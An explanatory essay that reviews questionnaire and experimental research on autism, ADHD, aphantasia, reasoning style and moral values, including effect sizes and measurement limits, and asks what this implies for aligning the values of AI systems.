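# Human cognitive diversity as evidence on how far minds can differ while sharing values

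## The question and how thinking and values are measured

Cognitive diversity is the variation among people in how they perceive, reason and understand one another. It includes ordinary differences in habit and temperament, differences that go with conditions such as autism or ADHD, changes that follow brain injury, and differences between people who grew up in different cultures. Psychologists have mostly studied this variation to learn how minds work or how to help people, but their results also bear on whether people who think differently care about different things.

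Two sisters choosing a care home for their father might go about it differently. One builds a spreadsheet of staffing ratios, inspection grades and fees. The other distrusts the figures, visits each home at lunchtime and judges it by how the staff talk to the residents. They argue about method for weeks, yet both want him to be safe and not lonely, and both would spend their savings on it. Two accountants who trained at the same firm might go through a charity's books in the same way, line by line, for different reasons. One is looking for waste, so that more money reaches the people the charity serves. The other is looking for money to steal that nobody would miss. Pairs of both sorts plainly exist, but examples can't show how common they are, or whether some ways of thinking make some kinds of caring unlikely.

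The answer matters to people who work on artificial intelligence. Many of them hope for value alignment, meaning AI systems whose aims and conduct fit human values, but those systems have no human brain, body or childhood. If what a mind values depends heavily on how it works, an AI that works differently is less likely to share our values. If values depend little on how a mind works, a strange design is no great obstacle in itself, but an AI that reasons as we do could still have different values, just as a dishonest accountant can reason the same way as an honest one. The human evidence may not extend to AI, because human minds may be nearly alike compared with all the minds that could exist.

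### Four things that studies run together

A *thinking style* is a person's habitual way of taking in and reasoning about information. A *moral judgment* is a verdict on an act, such as "that was wrong". *Values* are what a person cares about and weighs when choosing, and *conduct* is what the person does.

Suppose a manager takes credit for a junior colleague's work, and Ana, Bea and Carl all know it and would call it wrong. Ana minds on the junior's behalf and speaks up. Bea minds just as much but keeps quiet because she fears for her job. Carl correctly applies the rule about credit, but he doesn't mind that it was broken and says nothing. A survey of moral judgments would show no difference among the three. Observing their conduct would group Bea with Carl, although she shares Ana's values. Neither method would show how each of them worked out what had happened, whether from the dates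 on the emails or from the junior's face.

So a finding about one of the four does not settle the others. Greenberg, Holt and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds* that their work is limited by its reliance on self-report and its focus on moral judgments instead of behaviour or decisions.

Empathy involves both thinking and caring. Cognitive empathy, working out what another person thinks or feels, is part of thinking style. Affective empathy, responding to that person's state with a fitting emotion such as concern, is much closer to values. Greenberg and colleagues read earlier research as showing that autistic people on average have less cognitive empathy than other people and at least as much affective empathy, while psychopathy (a set of traits that includes callousness and lack of guilt) is associated with the reverse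 pattern. If that is right, the two conditions come close to a natural test of which kind of empathy matters for values.

The philosopher Ingo Brigandt points out in *Human Cognitive Diversity* that a label for thinking style, such as "analytic" or "holistic", also covers several separate traits, which individuals combine in different ways. Comparing two group averages hides those combinations and the spread inside each group.

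### The instruments

Much of the research on moral concerns uses the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, which the psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek released in 2008. It yields a score for each of five kinds of concern, or moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In the first half, respondents rate from 0 to 5 how relevant a consideration is when they decide what is right or wrong. One care item is "whether or not someone suffered emotionally". In the second half they agree or disagree with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue", which counts toward sanctity. Six answers feed each score, so scores run from 0 to 30. Politically moderate Americans average about 20 on care and fairness, about 16 on loyalty and authority, and under 13 on sanctity. (Two extra items, one of them about whether somebody was good at math,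 only catch people who aren't paying attention.)

These answers reflect people's beliefs about how they make moral judgments. Someone who rates suffering as extremely relevant may feel strongly about it, or may just believe that decent people do. A revised version, the MFQ-2, has 36 items. Its developers chose them from 50 candidates using answers from 3,902 people in 19 nations, according to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024).

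The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values are closer to values as the term is used here. They are conformity, tradition, benevolence, universalism, self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power and security. Benevolence covers the welfare of people one knows, and universalism the welfare of everyone and of nature. The European Social Survey uses a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, documented by GESIS, a German social science institute. Respondents read short portraits of other people and rate how similar each person is to them on a six-point scale. A benevolence portrait begins, "It's very important to him/her to help the people around him/her."

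Some people mark nearly everything as very much like them, so researchers usually subtract each person's average across all the items from their scores. If one respondent gives benevolence a 5 and averages 5 overall, while another gives it 4.5 and averages 3.5, their centred scores are 0 and +1. The second respondent puts benevolence further ahead of other aims, despite giving it a lower raw score. GESIS recommends centring because the relative weight of competing values drives attitudes and behaviour. However, researchers can't use centred scores to identify someone who cares rather little about everything.

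Sacrificial dilemmas are test cases in which harming one person would save several. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Participants judge whether pushing him is morally acceptable. A "yes" is ambiguous because a person may give it out of concern for the five or because killing the one doesn't trouble them much.

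Much of the research on autism measures thinking style with two questionnaires from Cambridge. The Autism Research Centre's *Empathy Quotient (EQ) for Adults* (2024) has 40 scored statements worth up to two points each. Men usually score about 42 out of 80 and women about 47. The Systemizing Quotient measures the drive to analyse or build rule-based systems. Its full revised form has 75 items, and the ten-item short form, the Autism Research Centre's *Systemizing Quotient-Revised (SQ-R)* (2018), includes "When I learn a language, I become intrigued by its grammatical rules."

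Researchers often standardise the two scores, subtract empathizing from systemizing, and sort people into five "cognitive types". In Greenberg and colleagues' version, the top 2.5 per cent on this difference are "Extreme Type S", the bottom 2.5 per cent are "Extreme Type E", and the middle 30 per cent count as balanced. The types are ranges on a continuous scale rather than distinct kinds of people.

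The Empathy Quotient combines reading people and caring about them in a single score. "I am good at predicting how someone will feel" earns the same points as "It upsets me to see an animal in pain", so a low total can come from missing social cues, not caring, or a mixture of the two. Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright (2004), which introduced the questionnaire, argued that the cognitive and affective sides of empathy usually "cannot be easily separated". Later researchers do score them separately, and only those separate scores are much use for distinguishing differences in thinking from differences in values. The questionnaire also treats some honesty as a lack of empathy, since people who say they would admit to disliking a friend's haircut lose points.

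Moral questionnaires can also contain items that overlap with empathy scales. The supplement to *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* lists "I am empathetic toward those people who have suffered in their lives" in the first pool of candidate care items for the revised moral questionnaire. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) If a care scale contains items like that, it correlates with an empathy scale partly because both ask about the same thing.

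### What self-report can miss

Apart from the dilemmas, all of these instruments rely on people describing themselves, and self-ratings of cognitive empathy are a poor guide to ability. *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (2019) pooled studies that had both questionnaire scores and performance on tasks, such as recognising what another person feels, and found a negligible relation between the two. According to *Measures of empathy and compassion*, a later review, the analysis covered 85 studies and 14,327 people, and questionnaire scores explained about 1 per cent of the variation in task performance. People may be bad judges of their own skill, or the questionnaires and the tasks may measure different things. Either way, a low questionnaire score for cognitive empathy is weak evidence that somebody reads others badly.

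Questionnaire and task scores agree somewhat better for affective empathy than for cognitive empathy. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, they correlated at 0.31 for affective empathy and at −0.06, effectively zero, for cognitive empathy. This may be partly because tasks for affective empathy commonly ask people how they feel, so both scores rely on self-report.

The errors may differ between groups. Agreeing that "Other people often say that I am insensitive" lowers a person's score on the Empathy Quotient, so an autistic person whom others regularly misread will score lower regardless of what they feel. Someone with psychopathic traits may know which answers look good. *Empathy Measurement in Autistic and Non-autistic Adults*, a systematic review, warns of an "alarming tendency" to characterise vulnerable groups with empathy measures "before sufficient validation".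 *A revised instrument for the assessment of empathy and Theory of Mind* cites earlier work that found no relation between self-reported altruism and actual behaviour.

### Effect sizes and overlap

Two numbers recur in this research. The correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two scores rise and fall together. Its square, the "variance explained", is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. Among 3,458 women in Greenberg and colleagues' larger sample, empathy and care scores correlated at r = 0.29, so empathy scores accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in care scores and left 92 per cent unexplained.

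For a gap between two groups the usual measure is d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from its group's average. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d also fixes how far the curves overlap. Del Giudice (2022), in *Measuring Sex Differences and Similarities*, gives the formula:

overlap = 2Φ(−d/2)

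Here d is the size of the gap, ignoring its sign, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The two curves cross halfway between the averages, d/2 from each. The higher group has a share Φ(−d/2) below the crossing point, and the lower group has an equal share above it. The common area is the sum of these two shares. For d = 0.2 the sum is 2 × Φ(−0.1) = 2 × 0.460, or 92 per cent. For d = 0.8 it is 2 × Φ(−0.4) = 2 × 0.345, or 69 per cent.

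| d | Overlap | Variance explained by group | Ratio of higher to lower group in the far tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 1% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 6% | 2.9 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 14% | 5.1 to 1 |

The last column is calculated for groups of equal size and covers people more than two standard deviations above the lower group's average. Two groups can share 69 per cent of their distributions while one of them supplies five-sixths of the people at an extreme. A large overlap is therefore only partly reassuring, because a near-total lack of concern for others is an extreme.

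Psychologists often call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Del Giudice notes that the statistician Jacob Cohen offered those labels only as rough guesses for planning studies, and that noisy measurement makes real differences look smaller than they are. Researchers' intuitions about d are also unreliable. In *Psychology Faculty Overestimate the Magnitude of Cohen's d Effect Sizes* (Schuetze and Yan, 2023), 261 academics matched values of d to pictures of overlapping curves, and their estimates were too high by about half a standard deviation.

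Overlap on one trait can also overstate how similar two groups are across a whole set of values, because small differences add up. If the groups differ by d = 0.2 on each of ten uncorrelated traits, the combined distance between them is √(10 × 0.2²), or about 0.63, and their overlap falls from 92 per cent on a single trait to 75 per cent across all ten.

Overlap also doesn't show where on the scale people stand. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) compared trust in science across 60 countries. India and Libya had the smallest overlap, sharing only 42 per cent of responses, yet the average in both countries was on the trusting side of the scale. Two groups may both value something and still differ clearly in how much they value it.

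### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as big as the observed one if there were truly no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p falls below 0.05. A higher p-value means the data don't rule out zero difference, but they may not rule out a sizeable one either.

Lakens, in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, imagines an experiment in which some participants carry heavy boxes and the researchers want to show that this has not changed their mood. With 15 people in each group, the average moods are 4.55 and 4.87, and p = 0.42. This does not show that the moods are the same, because the 90 per cent confidence interval, the range of true differences compatible with the data, runs from −0.99 to 0.35. If half a point is enough to matter, the data do not rule out a difference that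 large. With the same averages and 200 people in each group, the interval narrows to between −0.50 and −0.14, which indicates a real difference that is just barely too small to matter.

An equivalence test provides that second finding. Researchers decide in advance on the smallest difference they would care about, then test whether they can rule out anything larger in either direction. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calculates that even when the true difference is zero, researchers need 70 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of showing that d lies within ±0.5, and 429 per group for the same chance of showing that it lies within ±0.2.

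Greenberg and colleagues' main result is that autistic people "scored the same" on care as non-autistic people, but they base this on p-values of 0.32 for women and 0.39 for men, and list no equivalence test among their methods. They compared 166 autistic with 298 non-autistic women, and 142 autistic with 116 non-autistic men. A rough calculation suggests that these data rule out a gap much above d = 0.3 for either sex, but not one of 0.2. A fair summary would be that they found no large difference in stated concern. This is still useful, because even at d = 0.3 the two groups' distributions would overlap by 88 per cent.

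### What each kind of evidence could show

The idea that values depend on thinking has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, people with a certain kind of mind cannot have ordinary human values. A few well-documented exceptions would refute this. In the weak form, some ways of thinking make some values more or less likely, which can be tested only with effect sizes from decent samples.

Questionnaire studies measure thinking and moral concerns in the same people, so they test the weak form directly. They can show how strongly the two are correlated, but not which causes which. Experiments on moral judgment in autistic people can show whether those who read others differently still weigh harm and intention as most people do. Psychopathy is the opposite case, in which people who reason well may lack moral concern. Frontal brain injury comes closest to an experiment, because researchers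 can compare the same person before and after the damage, and a change in values would suggest a cause in the brain. But such patients are few, and their injuries seldom affect only one ability.

Surveys across countries can show whether populations with different habits of thought also rank values differently. Culture shapes both thinking and values, so a link between them across countries wouldn't show that one causes the other. Cross-cultural experiments add evidence of how people behave, such as how they divide money with a stranger, and ethnographic records add evidence of the moral rules that societies share.

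AI systems reason without a human brain, so they can provide evidence that comparisons among people cannot. Researchers have to infer a system's values from its answers and behavior. Language models also learn from vast amounts of human writing, so one that appears to share human values may have picked them up from that text. Its values would then be weak evidence of what a differently built mind would value without learning from human writing.

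## Questionnaire studies of thinking style and moral concerns

The psychologists Simon Baron-Cohen and Jonathan Haidt have both suggested that people can arrive at a moral code by more than one route. One is empathy, in which a person notices that somebody is suffering, is troubled by it, and concludes that causing such suffering is wrong. Another is systemizing, in which a person works out rules for how people should treat one another and follows them. If a grieving pupil misses the deadline for a school bursary by a day, someone who relies on empathy may want to waive it, while someone who relies on rules may object that the school turned away other late applicants, but both care how the school treats its pupils. If Baron-Cohen and Haidt are right, people who struggle to read others can still acquire ordinary moral concerns, though they may put more weight on fairness and less on care.

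Greenberg and colleagues, including both men, tested this idea with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They predicted that autistic people and strong systemizers would match other people on care, score higher on fairness, and score lower on loyalty, authority and sanctity. Moral psychologists call these last three the binding foundations because they hold groups together.

### Autistic and non-autistic adults

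The first sample consisted of 307 autistic and 415 non-autistic adults who volunteered through Cambridge research websites. The autistic participants reported having a formal clinical diagnosis. Women made up 72 per cent of the non-autistic group but 54 per cent of the autistic group, and the sexes differ on average in empathy and systemizing scores, so the researchers analysed men and women separately.

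As mentioned earlier, care scores did not differ significantly in either sex. The published p-values imply a gap of only about a tenth of a standard deviation among both women and men. A simple formula gives the smallest difference that such a comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting:

d ≈ 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual significance threshold in standard errors, and 0.84, the extra margin needed for results to reach significance four times in five. With groups of 307 and 415 people, the smallest difference the study would detect that often is 0.21 standard deviations. Testing the sexes separately raises this to 0.27 for women and 0.35 for men. If autistic men gave care a quarter of a standard deviation less weight than other men did, a study of this size would miss the difference about half the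 time.

The similarity in care is still informative because the two groups differed in how well they thought they understood other people. Among those who also completed the empathy questionnaire, autistic people scored clearly lower than non-autistic people on cognitive empathy, but the groups did not differ significantly on affective empathy (p = 0.17). Affective empathy correlated more strongly with care than cognitive empathy did, both among 85 autistic people (0.29 versus 0.12) and among 173 non-autistic people (0.39 versus 0.21). Some of the difference between the two kinds of empathy may come from the questionnaire, since people's ratings of their own cognitive empathy barely correlate with their ability.

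Autistic women scored higher than other women on fairness and lower on loyalty and authority. The published test statistics correspond to gaps of roughly 0.35, 0.34 and 0.28 standard deviations, so even on fairness, where the gap was largest, the two groups' distributions would overlap by about 86 per cent. Autistic men did not differ significantly from other men on any of the five moral foundations. In their abstract, Greenberg and colleagues nonetheless describe lower binding scores as a finding about autistic people in general.

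The results are also not enough to conclude that autism affects moral concerns only in women. For men, the p-value on fairness was 0.08, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.22 in the same direction. The study included too few men to distinguish a gap of 0.22 from one of 0.35.

Greenberg and colleagues also compared each person's fairness and care scores. Autistic women and autistic men both put fairness ahead of care, which the researchers count as support for their prediction. But non-autistic men did too. Only non-autistic women put care first, by a margin that barely reached significance.

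The most interesting result for the idea of two routes to morality is that systemizing and fairness scores were positively correlated among the 85 autistic people (r = 0.24) but not among the 173 non-autistic people (r = −0.04). Greenberg and colleagues suggest that autistic people may reach much the same moral judgments as everyone else by different mental processes. If so, two kinds of thinking support one set of values, which would encourage people who hope for value alignment in an unfamiliar kind of mind.

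The evidence for it is weak, though. With 85 people, a correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true value from 0.03 to 0.43. The difference between the two correlations is significant if tested alone (p is about 0.03), but the researchers report eight such pairs. If the eight were independent and there were no true differences, at least one pair would show a difference this significant about a quarter of the time.

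The sample also leaves out many autistic people, because volunteers had to find a research website and complete long written questionnaires. The results therefore provide little evidence about autistic people with an intellectual disability.

### Empathizing and systemizing in a larger sample

The second sample was much larger, with 7,595 visitors to YourMorals.org, a website where people fill in psychological questionnaires and compare their scores with others'. They completed the moral questionnaire and 20-item versions of the empathy and systemizing questionnaires, but nobody asked them whether they were autistic.

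Systemizing minus empathizing, the difference score that defines the five "cognitive types", correlated with care at −0.24 in both sexes. This correlation came almost entirely from empathizing, which the difference score alone can't show. Systemizing on its own correlated with care at only −0.09 among women and −0.04 among men, so people who scored high on systemizing gave care nearly as much weight as people who scored low.

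The prediction about fairness failed in this sample. Systemizing had no relation to fairness, and empathizing had a weak positive one. The content of the fairness scale may partly explain this. In one item, participants say whether they think it is immoral for children from wealthy families to receive large inheritances when children from poor families receive none, and a strict rule-follower could easily answer no.

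The table gives correlations from both samples, with the share of variance explained in brackets.

| Trait | Sample | Care | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective empathy | 85 autistic adults | 0.29 (8%) | 0.09 (1%) |
| Affective empathy | 173 non-autistic adults | 0.39 (15%) | 0.08 (1%) |
| Cognitive empathy | 85 autistic adults | 0.12 (1%) | −0.09 (1%) |
| Cognitive empathy | 173 non-autistic adults | 0.21 (4%) | 0.08 (1%) |
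| Total empathy score | 3,458 women | 0.29 (8%) | 0.13 (2%) |
| Total empathy score | 4,137 men | 0.28 (8%) | 0.13 (2%) |
| Systemizing | 85 autistic adults | −0.13 (2%) | 0.24 (6%) |
| Systemizing | 173 non-autistic adults | −0.30 (9%) | −0.04 (under 1%) |
| Systemizing | 3,458 women | −0.09 (1%) | −0.02 (under 1%) |
| Systemizing | 4,137 men | −0.04 (under 1%) | 0.02 (under 1%) |

The correlation of −0.30 between systemizing and care among 173 non-autistic adults stands out. It falls to −0.24 after controlling for sex and nearly disappears in the larger sample of thousands, so chance or who happened to volunteer probably explains much of it.

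A subset of 1,271 people had also taken the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which scores empathic concern (a measure of affective empathy) separately from perspective taking (a measure of cognitive empathy). Greenberg and colleagues used both scores, together with systemizing, to predict care. With the other two scores held fixed, each additional standard deviation of empathic concern predicted an increase in care of 0.52 standard deviations among women and 0.56 among men. Systemizing had a notable effect only among men, where each additional standard deviation predicted a decrease in care of 0.14 standard deviations. Together, the three scores explained 27 per cent of the variation in care among women and 31 per cent among men, a large share for this field.

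Some of that is an artefact of overlap between the empathy and care items. An empathic concern item about "tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me" closely resembles the care item about emotional suffering. The Empathy Quotient's item about an animal in pain closely resembles the care item about whether hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person can do. But the overlap is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because empathic concern was also the best predictor of fairness (0.31 among women and 0.45 among men), and the fairness items are mostly about rights and equal treatment.

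Three-quarters of the sample called themselves liberal and only 7 per cent conservative. Liberals tend to give loyalty, authority and sanctity low scores, so the sample probably varied less on those three than the general public does. Reduced variation weakens correlations, an effect called *range restriction*. For example, a true correlation of 0.30 shrinks to about 0.24 if the spread of one score is four-fifths of the population's. Neither empathizing nor systemizing correlated with loyalty or authority by more than 0.02. Range restriction of this size could obscure a weak relationship but not a strong one.

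Greenberg and colleagues' summaries do not always match their results. Their discussion says that systemizing types scored higher on fairness in the larger sample, but their results show empathizing types scoring higher. Their abstract says that systemizing was associated with liberty, a proposed sixth foundation covering resistance to domination, but systemizing scores did not correlate significantly with liberty in the 805 people tested on it. The difference score did correlate with liberty, mainly because people with low empathy were more likely to endorse economic liberty (r = −0.28 among women and −0.22 among men). Libertarians, who want the state to interfere little in either business or private life, were almost absent among extreme empathizers but made up 10 per cent of women and 17 per cent of men among extreme systemizers. But most people of every cognitive type were liberals.

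### Other studies of autistic adults and children

Loustau, Dungan and Young (2024) report independent data on adults in *Reduced Reporting of Social Comparison Emotions and Valuation of Group-Based Morals*. They gave the moral questionnaire to 18 autistic and 44 non-autistic adults in Boston, then to 205 autistic and 238 non-autistic adults online, and registered their predictions for the online study in advance. The online autistic group included people who were awaiting a diagnosis or considered themselves autistic without one. In both samples, autistic people scored lower on the binding foundations and no lower on care. In the online sample, they also scored slightly higher on fairness.

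Loustau and colleagues report effect sizes for the online sample of −0.16 for the binding foundations and 0.12 for fairness. These look tiny because each gap is divided by a spread that includes variation between questions as well as between people. Converted to an ordinary d, the gaps are about −0.27 and 0.22, and the autistic group scores about 0.1 higher on care. Two research teams using different volunteers have found much the same pattern, with autistic people giving care at least roughly the usual weight, fairness slightly more and group-directed values slightly less.

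The autistic people online still had lower binding scores than the comparison group after Loustau and colleagues adjusted for politics, age and gender. Adjusting for politics mattered because conservatives tend to score higher on the binding foundations and the autistic group was less conservative. Greenberg and colleagues did not know their autistic participants' politics, so politics may explain part of the gap they found among women.

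Loustau and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Autistic people may pay less attention to who belongs to which group, or they may dislike ambiguity, and breaches of loyalty or sanctity often have no clear victim. In either case, a way of thinking would make people somewhat less inclined toward certain values, as the weak form of the claim that values depend on thinking predicts. Neither explanation has been tested.

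The same participants imagined a rival with similar goals and much more success, and rated their envy and their pleasure at the rival's setbacks. Autistic people online reported less envy, and those in Boston reported less pleasure at the setbacks, but neither difference was significant in both samples. If either result holds up, autistic people may care a little less about their own rank. The fairness scores may not carry over to conduct. Loustau and colleagues point out that other researchers have found autistic children more willing than other children to accept unfair offers in economic games.

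Children have had less time than adults to learn which answers sound decent. Dempsey, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children*, played short illustrated stories to 25 autistic and 23 non-autistic children aged 8 to 12. In one story, a child punches another child in the stomach, and in a different story, a child takes all the cookies. If the children thought an act was bad, they chose one of five increasingly large red circles to show how bad. Each moral foundation had four stories, so the maximum score for each was 20.

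The autistic children averaged 16.9 on care, and the other children averaged 17.1. The groups did not differ significantly on any foundation, but a study this small can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, and care scores so near the maximum leave little room for a gap. The autistic children rated unfair acts as worse (13.2 against 10.4), a difference that was not significant (p = 0.07) but was in the same direction as the findings from adults.

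The autistic children also scored lower on verbal ability, averaging 85 compared with 103 for the others. The two groups' care scores were still nearly identical, which suggests that children don't need strong verbal reasoning to see a punch in the stomach as very wrong.

Autistic and other children differed most clearly over acts that hurt nobody, such as eating soup with a fork. Autistic children rated these about twice as bad as other children did. When they thought such an act was bad, autistic children recommended punishment 77 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for other children. Dempsey and colleagues suggest that autistic children may often be corrected or punished for breaking small social rules themselves, and so expect the same for others. If so, the difference comes from what the children have learned about rules, and autistic children may care about people just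 as much as other children do.

Some autistic people describe a much larger difference than the questionnaires show. In *I fit the category of the box*, a qualitative study of what autistic women and gender-diverse people think of autism questionnaires, participants described an intense sense of justice and said they were reluctant to compromise on it. One called it "such a fundamental part of being autistic". The moral questionnaire may not capture that intensity, since it measures how relevant people consider fairness, not what they would give up for it. Autistic people who feel strongly about justice may also be attributing to autism a feeling that many non-autistic people share.

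### ADHD and sensitivity to injustice

People with ADHD also have a reputation for being sensitive to injustice. Psychologists measure this sensitivity with separate scales for how strongly a person reacts to injustice as its victim, observer, beneficiary or perpetrator. According to *An English-Language adaptation and validation of the Justice Sensitivity Short Scales–8 (JSS-8)*, victim sensitivity reflects concern for oneself and tends to go with jealousy and distrust, while the other three kinds reflect concern for others and tend to go with empathy and social responsibility.

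Among 1,235 Germans aged 10 to 19, those with ADHD symptoms reported minding more than their peers when others wronged them, and less when they wronged somebody else. This pattern does not suggest a stronger concern for justice in general, but it need not reflect selfishness either. Young people with ADHD symptoms also reported more fear of rejection, and many have trouble getting along with other children, so their complaints of unfair treatment may often be accurate.

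### People without mental imagery

Aphantasia, the inability to form mental images, would make a good test case because it is a marked difference in how people think that has no obvious connection with what they care about. But no study appears to have directly compared the values of people with and without imagery. Researchers have found that people with aphantasia tend to react less strongly to harm they read about or imagine.

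Ji, Radomsky and Andrade (2026), in *Seeing is believing*, asked 32 people with aphantasia and 48 people with ordinary or vivid imagery to write a sentence hoping that a loved one was in a car accident, and then to imagine the accident. The people with aphantasia reported less anxiety, less guilt and a weaker sense of having done something morally wrong, but they judged the imagined accident just as severe and likely. Presumably they love their families as much as anyone does but found the scene less real. In *The role of visual imagery in story reading*, 47 people with aphantasia likewise felt less sympathy for the characters in a short story than 51 matched readers did.

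Monzel, Keidel and Reuter (2023), in *Is it really empathy?*, proposed that people with vivid imagery would score higher on empathy when they answered a questionnaire or read about a situation, but not when they could see the distress. If they are right, someone with aphantasia could score low on a written measure of empathy because they respond weakly to words, even if they care as much about real people as others do.

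Imagery also seems to influence verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas. People who think more in pictures than in words disapprove more often of sacrificing one person to save others. Giving people a distracting visual task makes them disapprove less, apparently because they picture the victim more readily than the people who would be saved. The imagined viewpoint may matter too. In *The perspective-simulating mind* (Ernst, Kronbichler and Meyer, 2026), 156 people read a trolley dilemma and described any mental picture they had formed. Those who pictured the footbridge scene from the outside found pushing someone off more acceptable than those who saw it through their own eyes, but were no more willing to do it themselves. The viewpoint may have shaped the verdict, or people may have filled in the picture afterwards. In any case, a person's verdict can evidently shift with how they picture a situation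 while their concern for the people in it stays the same.

### Reasoning ability and moral verdicts

People who reason well are more likely to accept harming one person to save several, which psychologists call a utilitarian judgment. *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* cites Patil and colleagues (2021) for this finding. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, show a similar pattern. (If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs five cents, not ten.) *Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012) found that libertarians did better on these puzzles than liberals or conservatives and were also more willing to accept sacrificial harm.

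The link between reasoning ability and utilitarian verdicts in sacrificial dilemmas is poor evidence that reasoning ability changes what people value, because those verdicts may not reflect greater concern for everyone's good. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* provides evidence that they often come from people who feel little reluctance to harm the victim. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, looked for greater concern for humanity among people who gave such verdicts and did not find it. These people tended to be more self-centred, to identify less with humanity as a whole and to be more lenient about plain wrongdoing.

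### Feeling, reasoning and political values

Libertarians are a useful group for studying reasoning separately from feeling because they pride themselves on reason. Iyer and colleagues drew on 157,804 American visitors to YourMorals.org, including 11,994 libertarians, though each person answered only some of the questionnaires. Greenberg and colleagues later used the same website and the same short empathy and systemizing scales, and some people may be in both samples, so agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation.

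About 80 per cent of the libertarians were men, compared with 51 per cent of the liberals, so the table compares men only. A positive d means libertarian men scored higher than the group named at the top of the column.

| Measure | Liberal men | Conservative men |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −1.07 | −0.23 |
| Authority | 0.04 | −1.44 |
| Empathic concern | −0.81 | −0.33 |
| Perspective taking | −0.27 | 0.17 |
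| Systemizing | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Enjoyment of hard thinking | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Openness to experience | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| Sensitivity to disgust | −0.07 | −0.49 |

Libertarian and liberal men score similarly on every measure of thinking style, but they differ by more than a standard deviation on care, and their one large difference in temperament is in empathic concern. On Schwartz's values questionnaire, libertarian men similarly score about a standard deviation lower than liberal men on universalism and half a standard deviation lower on benevolence. Libertarian men do have moral commitments, since they score far above liberals on economic liberty, but they put less weight on other people's welfare.

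Libertarian men report taking other people's perspectives slightly more than conservative men do, but they score lower on both empathic concern and care. People can apparently make a habit of considering how things look to others without giving others' suffering more weight.

In Greenberg and colleagues' larger sample, each standard deviation of empathic concern went with 0.56 standard deviations of care among men, other things equal. Libertarian and liberal men differed by 0.81 standard deviations in empathic concern, so as a rough estimate, this trait might account for a difference in care of about 0.45, or about two-fifths of the actual gap. The same calculation for systemizing gives about 0.03. Overlapping questions inflate the figure for empathic concern, and libertarians may exaggerate how unemotional they are because they admire that trait. Even if both problems halved the figure,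 empathic concern would still predict care far better than systemizing does.

Libertarian and conservative men differ by 1.44 standard deviations in how much weight they give authority, and they also differ moderately in openness, enjoyment of hard thinking and performance on the reflection puzzles. So habits of thought may have more to do with respect for authority than with care for others, but they are unlikely to explain most of the gap. If enjoyment of hard thinking and respect for authority correlated at −0.3, a difference of 0.49 standard deviations in the first would produce a difference of only about 0.15 in the second. Conservatives are also more sensitive to disgust, a difference in feeling that is as large as any of those in thinking. Religion and upbringing probably matter too, and they could shape both how people think and which authorities they respect.

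## Experiments on moral judgment in autistic people

On questionnaires, autistic people give care roughly the same weight as other people do, but the questions are mostly about suffering and fairness in the abstract. In experiments, people judge particular acts. Researchers change one detail at a time to learn which details affect the judgment, and whether trouble reading other people leads to different judgments.

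### Moral rules and conventions

The simplest experiments test whether people distinguish between hurting somebody and breaking a local custom. A researcher describes one child who hits another and one who wears pyjamas to school, then asks how bad each act is and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Margoni and Surian (2016) write in *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder* that by about the age of three, children judge hitting more harshly than breaking a custom and treat its wrongness as less dependent on what an authority permits. The question about the teacher is useful because a child who has only memorised what gets people into trouble has no reason to keep objecting to hitting once the teacher allows it.

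The psychologist James Blair gave this task to autistic children in *Morality in the autistic child* (1996) and compared those who passed false-belief tests with those who failed. In the best-known of these tests, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child says where Sally will look. A child who answers "in the box" has missed that Sally still thinks the marble is in the basket. Both groups distinguished moral rules from conventions, as Fadda, Parisi and colleagues (2016) recount in *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*. So children can apparently grasp that hurting people is a special kind of wrong before they can work out what someone else believes.

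Blair's participants might only have been reacting to the thought of a victim in tears. Leslie, Mallon and DiCorcia (2006), in *Transgressors, victims, and cry babies*, tested this with a story about a child who cries although nobody has wronged him, as a child might when a friend won't give him her own biscuit. Autistic children who failed false-belief tests still distinguished this child from a real victim. But tears do seem to affect how severely autistic children judge. In a later experiment that Margoni and Surian describe, autistic schoolchildren judged a wrong act more harshly if the victim cried, while non-autistic children did not.

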